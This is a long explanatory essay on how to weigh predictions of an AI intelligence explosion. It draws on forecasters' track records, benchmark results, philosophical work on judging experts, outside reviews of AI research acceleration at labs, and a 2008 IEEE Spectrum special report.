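Kurzweil marked the claim about clothing and jewelry as correct, arguing that people carried computers in shirt pockets and on belt loops, wore iPods as pins and had computers in their hearing aids. In a defence of the "dozen computers" quoted in the online discussion, he counted each core of a processor as a separate computer and said people would pass a dozen very soon.

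Rennie was willing to count phones, music players and even credit cards with chips as computers. But he asked how many people carried more than a dozen of these devices, and how many of the devices formed a network or had a high-resolution display. He thought that Kurzweil often attached a doubtful detail to a statement that was plainly right. Nobody would have objected if Kurzweil had said only that computers would come in many sizes and shapes.

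Armstrong told his volunteers to read each prediction as someone in 1999 would have understood it, and to give no credit for ambiguity. A phone in a shirt pocket would probably fail that test, because few readers in 1999 would have called it "embedded in clothing". One person in the online discussion called the prediction wrong but said the idea was much harder to come up with than some of Kurzweil's others.

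Kurzweil also predicted that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used", and his defence of this prediction is even weaker. He pointed to their use in image sensors and cited analysts who expected the chips to make up 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015. Rennie cited a similar projection as evidence that the chips were a niche product.

The volunteers' ratings are more believable than Kurzweil's because they followed rules set in advance and had no reputation to protect. Armstrong also gave Kurzweil two extra years, accepting anything that came true by 2011. The volunteers may have overlooked some recent technology or marked predictions as false because Kurzweil had worded them badly, but such mistakes probably don't explain the whole gap between 86% and a third.

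Even an agreed percentage would not measure Kurzweil's skill, because nobody knows how well other informed people would have done. The volunteers had to give full marks for easy predictions, such as China becoming a powerful economic player, though that one may look easier now than it did in 1999. Many predictions also depend on one another, so someone who correctly expects computers to get faster can make ten correct predictions about laptops, phones and supercomputers. Rennie also objected to the praise for Kurzweil's 1990 forecast of a society that works and shops online. By 1987, the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

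Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, from the same book, did much worse. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports that volunteers judged more than half of them strongly wrong. A commenter who had looked through them thought the main errors were about new kinds of hardware and biology, such as carbon nanotube chips. Kurzweil did better on software. He correctly expected wide use of neural networks and live captions for speech, and some of these predictions had come true only in the previous few years.

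Kurzweil considers the curves showing exponential growth in computing power per dollar his most important predictions, and he says they stayed on course. Rennie agreed that Kurzweil was very good on trends. But the 2009 and 2019 results suggest that a correct trend is a poor guide to what people will build with the extra computing power and how soon they will use it, and Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity depends on both.

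Vinge said he would be surprised if a singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. None came before 2005, so the first half of his forecast was right, but the second half is still open. As of October 2026, no AI system surpasses people "in every intellectual and creative dimension", the standard he used in 2010.

Vinge never gave a probability, so his error will be hard to measure if 2030 passes without a singularity. His Brier score would be 0.81 if "surprised" meant that he gave the window a 90% chance, and 0.36 if it meant 60%. In 2010 he called the singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic outcome" on that schedule, so a world war or similar disaster would also excuse a miss.

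### Forecasts that were too cautious

Recent forecasters have often made the opposite mistake. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a tournament on threats to humanity that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

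One question was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In its later review of the tournament, the institute reported that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts on the subject 8.6%. Those forecasts would have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

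Both groups also underestimated progress on three other tests, two of general knowledge and reading and one of mathematics, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation. But the errors are not independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models raised scores on all the tests.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, made a similar mistake about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 33% forecast for 2030.

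The error looks larger in percentages than in the number of problems. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the experts had expected about two. Earlier models had solved only one each, but not all the same one, and together they had already solved three. The forecast was still far too low, but solving a few more problems than expected on a small test doesn't amount to five years of progress.

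Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and an AI newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outdo workers at every task by 2030, so the group expected unusually fast progress.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | End of 2024 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
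| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | About $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

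Two of the five test forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The error in the high forecast may be due more to faults in the test than to poor forecasting. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit found that the tests rejected correct solutions to at least 59.4% of 138 frequently failed problems. These make up about 82 of the 500 problems in the set, which would make a score of 88% very hard to reach honestly.

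Epoch was most struck by how far forecasters underestimated revenue. The survey organisers had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch calculated that starting from the correct figure and assuming threefold growth would still have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion. The same forecasters greatly overestimated how much the public would worry about technology, so even people who expect rapid progress in AI can misjudge its effects in either direction.

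### Does a good record on benchmarks carry over?

Armstrong and Sotala thought a forecaster's record on smaller steps towards AI should count as evidence about the larger claim. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly plans to find the panelists who do best on questions such as the one about programming and see what they believe about other topics.

The case for doubting someone's other forecasts after one fails is that people base their forecasts on a general picture of how AI works. Someone who thought in 2022 that AI was ten years away from a gold medal in mathematics misjudged how fast it was learning to reason. That person should be less sure of other forecasts based on the same picture, including doubts about automated research.

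Epoch's review also contains the best evidence against it. Forecasters who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better on the 2025 questions than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was small enough to be chance. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what they mean. Epoch gives the example of Eli Lifland, who helped write a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, and Ege Erdil, who expects human-level AI to take decades. One crucial disagreement between them is about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI.

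A correct forecast supports one view over another only to the extent that the two views predicted different things. Suppose people who expect an early singularity gave a test result a 60% chance and people who expect a late one gave it 50%. If the result happens, a reader who had thought the two views equally likely should now give the early one only about a 55% chance of being right.

Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes research difficult. RE-Bench was designed to measure skill at AI research, but Epoch notes that its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real projects can involve millions of lines of code. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI often reaches the top of a leading benchmark within two years of the test's release, after which the test can't measure further progress. They add that the field has no collection of settled AGI forecasts to check anyone's judgment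 against.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguished between progress that comes from steady work and progress that needs a new idea, whose timing is much harder to predict. Recent benchmark gains have been regular enough for forecasters to extend the trend, though some of their forecasts missed by a lot. People who predicted those gains accurately deserve more trust about what comes next if the same kind of work is enough to automate AI research, but their record is much less relevant if automation needs a new idea.

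The most useful forecasts would be about events that the two sides expect at very different times. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI completing software projects that take several weeks without human help, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either event would force people with long timelines to revise their assumptions, and forecasters who gave a date and a probability for it now would have a record directly relevant to an intelligence explosion.

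## What makes a claim or an expert credible?

Nobody yet has a record of predictions about intelligence explosions that can be checked against outcomes, so readers have to judge the people who discuss them in other ways. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade above 10%. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport answered such warnings by saying that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. Both men know far more about the subject than most of their readers.

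The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between two such people without becoming an expert. He listed five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by third parties, including degrees and other credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

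Goldman thought track records might be the most useful of the five sources of evidence, and he called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed". Other philosophers are less hopeful. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that laypeople can reliably reach better-justified beliefs by rating the experts.

### Arguments that a reader can only half check

Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" if a layperson has no way to tell whether it is true. Technical arguments contain many such statements. A lay reader can follow why AI progress would accelerate if r, the return to research effort, were above 1, but can't tell whether r is 1.2 or 0.8.

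Goldman suggests watching how two experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other doesn't, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth answers are a weaker sign of knowledge, because practice in debating produces them too.

Readers can check whether each side in the singularity dispute describes the other fairly and answers its best points. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario of rapid progress, disputes six theses of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. The AI Futures Project also links to three debates between members of the two camps. But if both sides argue fairly and well, this check can't show which is more credible. For example, researchers need measurements to find out whether experiments must grow along with the models, and the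 better debater may be wrong about it.

### When agreement counts

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, and an expert then endorses it. She endorses 80% of true claims of this kind and 40% of false ones, so her endorsement is twice as likely if the claim is true. The odds therefore double from 1:1 to 2:1, which is a probability of about 67%. The effect of further endorsements depends on where they come from.

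| Who endorses the claim | Odds that it is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Three equally good experts who reached their views separately | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| One expert and two people who repeat her | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| One expert and two people who lean on her but do some checking | 2.9 to 1 | 74% |

In the last row, each of the two is 1.2 times as likely to agree with her when the claim is true as when it is false. Goldman shows that even a partly independent follower may add no evidence. If a colleague agrees with her 80% of the time whether or not she is right, his agreement does not change the odds that the claim is true. A second expert's agreement supports a claim only if that expert would have been more likely to disagree had the claim been false.

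Experts who share an employer may not be independent of one another. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, Hubinger publicly supported him. Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026) described Hubinger as an OpenAI data scientist, but Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* called him another Anthropic researcher, which fits his own remark that Anthropic is trying its best. Salon's readers would have thought that the warning had support from someone at a rival company rather than from a colleague.

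Shared training has a similar effect, since people who learned the same arguments from the same teachers may have the same blind spots. A shared source is easier to notice. For example, the forecasters who came to expect recursive self-improvement (RSI) sooner after METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic were all reacting to the same document. Agreement among twelve of them is closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve, though any who looked hard for other explanations of the speed-up add some evidence of their own.

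Sceptics borrow from one another too. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* endorses a complaint by Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, that insiders know little about the fields in which they imagine disaster. The writer admits to lacking Marcus's knowledge, so the two count as roughly one opinion.

### Credentials and outside reviews

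A credential shows only that other experts approved of the work they assessed, and no institution awards one for forecasting intelligence explosions. Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel prize recognises his contribution to AI, but it doesn't cover his view, reported by Prospect, that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

Outside reviewers can appraise a company's claims about itself. A reviewer invited by the company is more believable if it contradicts some of those claims than if it confirms them all. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data at the company's invitation. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. Anthropic had also said that those models had not crossed its early-warning threshold, which 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as AI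 speeding up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. METR, however, thought it plausible that they had crossed it.

Readers still have to take much of the review on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. METR kept the right to say which findings depended on redacted evidence, so readers know where they are relying on its judgment.

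The public figures allow a partial check. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include models from other labs. All these figures show some acceleration, but several are well below a doubling. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's warning that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier years used for comparison, which would make the recent acceleration look greater than it is.

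### Interests on both sides

Company leaders can benefit from making bold claims. Salon argues that talk of building something powerful enough to end humanity flatters them and helps attract investment. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public.

Campaigners and critics have interests too. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* points out that organisations warning about AI have received many millions in Silicon Valley funding, though it accepts that many of the people involved believe what they say. Critics may have newsletters to fill and a reputation for scepticism that they would lose if they changed their minds. Companies can also pay for doubt. One Percent Rule's *AI And The Merchants of Doubt* quotes a tobacco executive's 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product". An AI company that feared regulation would have a similar reason to promote experts who call the dangers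 speculative.

Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs. Researchers with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions in 38% of their reports, and those with drug-company funding in only 5%. This gap is a good reason to be wary of industry funding, but it doesn't show that any particular drug failed. Some of it could arise because companies pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well. Goldman advises readers to trust an expert who shows no sign of bias over one who is clearly biased, but only if they have no other evidence. In the singularity dispute, though, both sides usually have something to gain.

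The arithmetic of witnesses also explains why a motive doesn't refute an argument. Suppose the head of a lab would announce an acceleration whether or not there was one. The announcement should then leave the reader's opinion unchanged, since it isn't evidence for or against an acceleration. The reader can examine the data instead, because r has the same value whoever measures it.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which means they failed at more than half. A company trying only to impress investors might have left out the failures, though OpenAI could also point out that the completion rate had doubled from 23% in March.

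Sincere bias is harder to detect than a financial interest. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compares attending a conference on AI risk to visiting somebody else's church. He thought the experts he met were well-meaning, but that their shared belief led people to accept claims without much evidence. Goldman worried more about such biases than about money, because if a whole field shares one, asking a second expert won't reveal it. A university department where nobody wants to look gullible could share a bias too.

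### Quick feedback and slow feedback

Goldman uses the example of an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130 to show how laypeople can check a track record. Few people can say today whether it will happen, but anyone there on the day can look up and see. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something about the subject.

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion can't be checked yet, and people disagree even about how smaller forecasts are doing. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's findings put progress several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The same month, Naam wrote in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI's performance on real research tasks fell far short of the scenario. Mowshowitz judged the scenario by the pace of improvement at Anthropic, while Naam used the length of the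 tasks that AI can finish inside OpenAI and Google.

When experts have no relevant record, people often trust the experts' instincts instead. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, examines when this is reasonable. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgment and Klein for studying skilled professionals, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions and can sometimes recognise an infection before a blood test detects it. Long-range political forecasters meet neither, and in one large study they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Whether or not the conditions are met, an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

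People who forecast AI progress over a few months come close to meeting the conditions. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her 14 January forecast of the length of software task that the best AI system would complete half the time by the end of the year. Her median forecast was 24 hours. By 5 March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she already considered her forecast much too conservative. She got this feedback in seven weeks, but it wasn't very clear, because the uncertainty range around the 12-hour estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours.

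Lab researchers get feedback on their training runs, but nobody gets it on predictions about a runaway loop of AI self-improvement. Kahneman and Klein warn that people who are skilled at one task are often overconfident about a neighbouring one. A financial analyst may be good at judging a company's prospects and still have no idea whether its shares are underpriced. Lab researchers are in the same position when they go from judging training runs to predicting a runaway loop.

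These conditions apply to intuition, not to calculations that others can inspect. Chan and colleagues set out the assumptions behind their model of an explosion, so a critic can replace any of them. Without a derivation, an estimate such as "more than 10% within a decade" is only as good as the forecaster's intuition.

Kahneman and Klein also found that simple formulas often beat human judgment in unpredictable fields. But these formulas need a set of similar past cases and conditions that stay much the same. An intelligence explosion would change the conditions, so the finding does not support predicting the date of a singularity by extending a trend line.

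### Which expertise is relevant?

Prospect complains that the public assumes the people who build AI "surely" know best. They do know best about some parts of singularity claims, but these claims also raise questions that belong to other fields.

| Question | Who is best placed to answer | What they can't settle alone |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI do the research that improves AI? | Machine-learning researchers, especially at frontier labs | Whether each round of research brings larger gains |
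| Do returns grow or shrink, and will chips run short? | Economists who study innovation | What next year's systems will be able to do |
| How likely is it by a given date? | Forecasters with scored records | How the technology works |
| Does human intelligence depend on something that machines lack? | Neuroscientists and cognitive scientists | Whether machines could succeed in another way |

How much each field matters depends on the version of the singularity. Neuroscience matters a great deal to Kurzweil's version, because he expected brain research to supply the software, but much less to an intelligence explosion driven by AI research, which requires only that the software works. Assessing predictions of extinction also requires experts in other fields, such as biology or weapons, and Marcus noticed this gap.

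Goldman distinguishes knowing the right answers in a field from knowing the state of the evidence and what leading researchers think of it. Nobody can yet prove that they have the first kind of expertise about intelligence explosions. Many people have the second kind, and readers can fairly expect them to say which parts of the evidence are weak.

### The case for responsible scepticism

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) considers how a careful sceptic should treat claims about the singularity in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He describes a "superintelligence perspective" made up of three claims: within a few years, AI will do most of the work of building better AI, which will speed up progress dramatically; this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human; and the world will change radically soon afterwards.

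In Williams's account, a responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly and doesn't dismiss today's systems as fancy autocomplete or assume that human thought involves something no machine could reproduce. The sceptic doubts the speed and scale that the three claims predict. Williams broadly shares these doubts, but he knows of no decisive argument against the perspective, so he thinks sceptics must allow that it may be right and governments should take that possibility seriously. He adds that the best sceptical arguments show only that change will be slower, smaller or more uneven than supporters expect, not that AI is heading in another direction.

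The distinction between direction and speed is useful, but in drawing it he concedes less than the title of his essay suggests, because speed is part of what "intelligence explosion" means. Someone who thinks AI will help build better AI at a steady pace agrees about the direction but rejects the explosion.

One of Williams's reasons for doubt is that extraordinary things rarely happen, so a reader should begin with a low probability. The earlier example of three independent experts shows how much the starting point matters. Their endorsement would raise a starting probability of 1% to only about 7%, but one of 20% to 67%. Williams's principle doesn't specify a starting figure. The history of the world economy suggests a low one, while the recent history of AI benchmarks suggests a higher one.

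Williams cites two examples as evidence for the other side. Superforecasters failed to foresee AI's mathematics gold medal, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of "AI 2027", wrote a scenario in 2021 about AI up to 2026 that has held up well. One successful scenario, picked out afterwards, is weaker evidence than a full record that includes the failures. Both examples also concern what AI can do, which responsible sceptics already accept, and provide little evidence about how fast a feedback loop would run.

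New METR results support his view that progress will be uneven. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update that included tasks requiring judgment. One task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs AI produced useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

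### One claim put to every test

The claim that "an intelligence explosion is likely by 2028" needs a definition before anyone can test it. "Likely" should mean more than 50%, and "by 2028" could mean by the end of that year. Chan and colleagues use "explosion" to mean that years of progress are compressed into months. Fitting three years of progress into six months would require six times the old pace. METR estimates Anthropic's pace at about twice the old one, with an upper limit of three times.

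The feedback loop is coherent, and METR's report is evidence that it has begun to work in at least one company. But the argument has three steps. AI must become able to do nearly all the research, shortages of chips and experiments must not stop the acceleration, and both must happen within about two years. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three is only 51%. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October 2026, up from 13% in March. If that rise continued in a straight line, they would approach 100% around the middle of 2028, but even an eight-hour task is much smaller than a research project.

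Many of the forecasters who now expect an early intelligence explosion have read the same redacted report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The 2023 survey of AI researchers implied a far lower probability, though its respondents had not seen recent systems.

In a third-party appraisal, METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the 12 months from October 2026, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion. The forecast also extends more than a year beyond that period.

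The interests of the labs and their critics make the labs' announcements and the critics' denials less credible, but those interests don't change the task data or the value of r.

People who expected rapid progress on benchmarks have been right more often than many who doubted it, and they deserve some credit for that. But none of them has a track record of predicting feedback loops in which AI improves itself.

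A forecaster's gut feeling about 2028 doesn't meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition. A lab researcher can assess the first step of the argument and an economist the second, so a credible forecast would have to draw on both.

It is reasonable to believe from this evidence that AI is speeding up AI research and that an explosion by the end of 2028 is possible, but the evidence is too weak to call one likely. That claim would be much stronger if Anthropic's pace rose from twice to four times the old rate without a matching increase in staff or chips, and if independent reviewers could see the figures.

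## How have magazines and special reports weighed the idea?

Magazine editors do some of this judging for their readers when they choose the experts, set the questions and write the headlines. In June 2008, IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of a large association of electrical and electronics engineers, published an unusually thorough special report on the singularity. Its contributors included neuroscientists, an economist, a roboticist, a nanotechnology researcher, a philosopher and Vinge himself.

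### How Spectrum chose its witnesses

In his introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, IEEE Spectrum editor Glenn Zorpette said the magazine had invited articles from half a dozen people whose work was central to the singularity. With a few exceptions, they had never publicly embraced or rejected the idea. Choosing such writers was sensible, because people who haven't taken a side have less to lose by following the evidence. But the exceptions mattered because they included Vinge, who had launched the modern movement, and the economist Robin Hanson, who had organised a debate about Vinge's idea ten years earlier.

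Zorpette complained of "respectful and essentially credulous articles in the science press" and thought editors ran them because some believers had impressive achievements, usually in fields unrelated to neuroscience or biology. He objected mainly to Kurzweil's conclusion that some people alive today will live indefinitely. His stated reason for rejecting it, "because we all know it's wrong", isn't an argument.

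He was more convincing when he argued that forecasters tended to predict a singularity just early enough to save them from death. Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* makes the same objection to prophets who expect the biggest event in history within their own lifetimes. The objection is a reason to check Kurzweil's dates closely, but Armstrong and Sotala later found little sign that forecasters in general follow this pattern.

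Readers disagreed about which side the special report took. The Foresight Institute's *Which ways to advanced nanotechnology* called it sceptical overall. In *IEEE Special Report On the Singularity*, jbcarr83 (2008), a reader of the technology site Slashdot, thought most of the articles said a singularity would happen. Both impressions are understandable because the contributors were testing different claims. Nanowerk's *The singularity* (2008) reprinted one-line summaries of most of the articles, which help to sort them by claim.

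| Contributor | Claim under test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Glenn Zorpette, editor | People alive today can escape death by uploading their minds | No, though a machine will one day be conscious |
| John Horgan, science writer | Brain science will soon make uploading possible | No |
| Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, neuroscientists | A machine can be conscious | Yes, eventually |
| Rodney Brooks, roboticist | A machine can have human-level intelligence | Yes, and people will become more like machines |
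| Robin Hanson, economist | Machine intelligence could transform economic growth | Yes, possibly within a century |
| Richard Jones, nanotechnology researcher | Tiny robots will repair the human body | Not in the form that believers imagine |
| Alfred Nordmann, philosopher | Technology is accelerating towards a singularity | No |
| Vernor Vinge, computer scientist and novelist | Superhuman intelligence is coming | Probably, and perhaps very suddenly |

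Most contributors accepted that intelligent machines are possible, and most of those who discussed uploading or immortality rejected the promised dates. Good's feedback loop received less attention. Hanson mentioned an intelligence explosion but thought it unlikely any time soon.

### Does a singularity need a conscious machine?

Kurzweil expected brain science to supply the software for intelligent machines. Horgan tests that expectation in his article in IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008). He includes a common estimate that the hardware would have to perform 10¹⁶ operations a second, based on a quadrillion connections between neurons, each handling about ten signals a second. Kurzweil's figure for all living brains, 10²⁶ operations a second, also works out to 10¹⁶ per person for ten billion people.

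Horgan objected that neuroscientists didn't understand the brain's software, meaning how it encodes information. A neuron might convey information by how often it fires, by the exact timing of each signal or by firing in step with many others. The neuroscientist Wolf Singer thought the brain probably used several codes. Without knowing these codes, nobody could read a memory out of a brain, let alone move a whole mind into a computer. The neurobiologist Steven Rose also suspected that genes and hormones do some of the brain's computing, in which case the hardware estimate could be too low by many orders of magnitude.

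Koch was one of the sceptics Horgan cited and also co-wrote the next article with Tononi, so the two pieces are not fully independent. Koch and Tononi thought that people would eventually build a conscious machine, and they worked out what it would need by ruling out things consciousness doesn't require. Dreamers are conscious while almost cut off from the world, and some patients remain conscious after losing language or normal emotion, so a machine could be conscious with little contact with the world and without language or normal emotion.

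They argued that a conscious machine would need "integrated information", a measure of how many states a system can distinguish as a single whole. A one-megapixel camera whose pixels are either on or off can record 2 to the power of 1,000,000 different images. But each pixel works alone, so cutting the sensor into a million pieces would lose nothing, whereas cutting the connections in the relevant parts of a brain would destroy the experience.

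Koch and Tononi proposed a practical test. An examiner shows the machine a picture and asks it to describe briefly what is happening, which objects are present and how they relate. No program in 2008 came close to passing.

Consciousness matters to Kurzweil's singularity because uploading would not save anyone from death if the copy had no experiences. Good's version does not depend on consciousness, since a machine could design a better machine without being conscious. Zorpette was therefore wrong to write that a conscious machine is central to every version of the idea.

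### Two readings of economic history

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson based his case on long-run growth rather than computing. He divided human history into eras of fairly steady growth, measured by population in the earliest era and by economic output in the latest.

| Era | Time to double | Speed-up over the previous era | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | – | 9 |
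| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

Hanson wrote that if growth sped up by another 60 to 250 times, the world economy would double in "somewhere from a week to a month". His own figures give a longer doubling time, between about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) and three months (15 years divided by 60).

The date is even less certain. If each era lasts a similar number of doublings, a jump is already overdue. Hanson also compared the industrial era with the growth of animal brains, which he said doubled 16 times before humans appeared, and got a date of around 2075. But six more doublings of 15 years each would take until nearly 2100. He was extending a pattern with only two reasonably well-documented jumps, and he admitted that his view of the earliest eras was speculative.

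Hanson's account of the cause is more useful. Because a large economy has many parts, a huge improvement in one part does little for the whole. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly make manufacturing cheaper, and manufacturing was less than 10% of the American economy. Wages made up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so cheap substitutes for human workers could change the whole economy. Hanson thought the best way to build such substitutes within a century was to scan a human brain and simulate its neurons one by one, without needing to understand how the mind works. The first such machine might cost billions of dollars, and the millionth copy only thousands.

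He compared jobs to land and improving machines to a rising sea. Machines take over some tasks and make the remaining human tasks more valuable, which is why automation had mostly raised wages. But if many jobs lie on a plateau just above the water, a small further rise floods them all. Growth would then speed up because machines can be made faster than workers can be trained, computing prices fall faster than the economy grows, and a larger computer industry improves its products faster. Hanson's singularity therefore requires neither superintelligence nor Good's feedback loop.

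Hanson also gave evidence against Kurzweil. He wrote that growth in world output had been fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, and that the figures offered little support for the idea that innovation was accelerating.

In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) argued that innovation had slowed. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought the inventions of his own lifetime had made far less difference.

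This argument depends on which inventions one counts. One reader commented on the article that he agreed with Nordmann at first, but then listed the important changes since about 1957 and found so many that he changed his mind. He added that a singularity doesn't require past acceleration. He thought the real question was whether people could build an AI that improves itself, which he said Nordmann hardly discussed.

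Nordmann and Hanson both looked at the sudden rise in output that began around 1750. Hanson called it a singularity, while Nordmann attributed it to capitalism and said that new markets and a finer division of labour are not the same as technical progress. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes about whether AGI will transform society are best understood as philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technology rather than about the technology itself. That describes these two articles well, but it fits the present argument over r, the return to research effort, less well because better data from the labs could change both sides' estimates.

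Nordmann's argument against extrapolation was stronger. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, lasted partly because chip companies adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to keep to it. Brain research had no such plan, but believers in the singularity applied the same curve to it.

His example was a device that lets people send signals from the brain to a computer. The transmission rate rose from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, and enthusiasts predicted communication as fast as speech by 2020. At eight bits a letter, the rate in 2020 would be about 22 letters a minute if it kept rising by the same amount each year, or about 180,000 if it kept rising by the same percentage. People speak at several hundred letters a minute, so neither projection matches the prediction.

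In 2023, teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco reported brain implants that let paralysed patients communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. The 2020 date was wrong, but the devices improved much more than Nordmann's tone suggested.

He also suggested a reason experts tolerate wild claims. In large multidisciplinary projects, an electronics engineer has to trust the physiologist, and both have to trust the economist. Researchers who would challenge an extravagant claim in their own field let it pass in someone else's, especially when they are applying for funding together. If he is right, some of the signatories on a long list drawn from many fields may be relying on the others' judgment rather than their own.

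### When editors sharpen an article

In *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, Jones (2008) examined the nanobots that Kurzweil's version of the singularity relies on to repair the body and, in some accounts, to record the brain from inside. Jones described the promise of molecular nanotechnology as an end to scarcity, death and the body's faults. The engineer Eric Drexler had popularised that vision in 1986 with the idea of tiny machines that would build things atom by atom.

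Jones's wider objection to such designs is that engineering on this scale differs from ordinary engineering because molecules constantly jostle the parts and surfaces stick together. Living cells work because they exploit these conditions. In *The future of nanotechnology*, an article for physicists, Jones called fears of self-replicating machines devouring the Earth probably mistaken, but thought radical nanotechnology could still bring great benefits.

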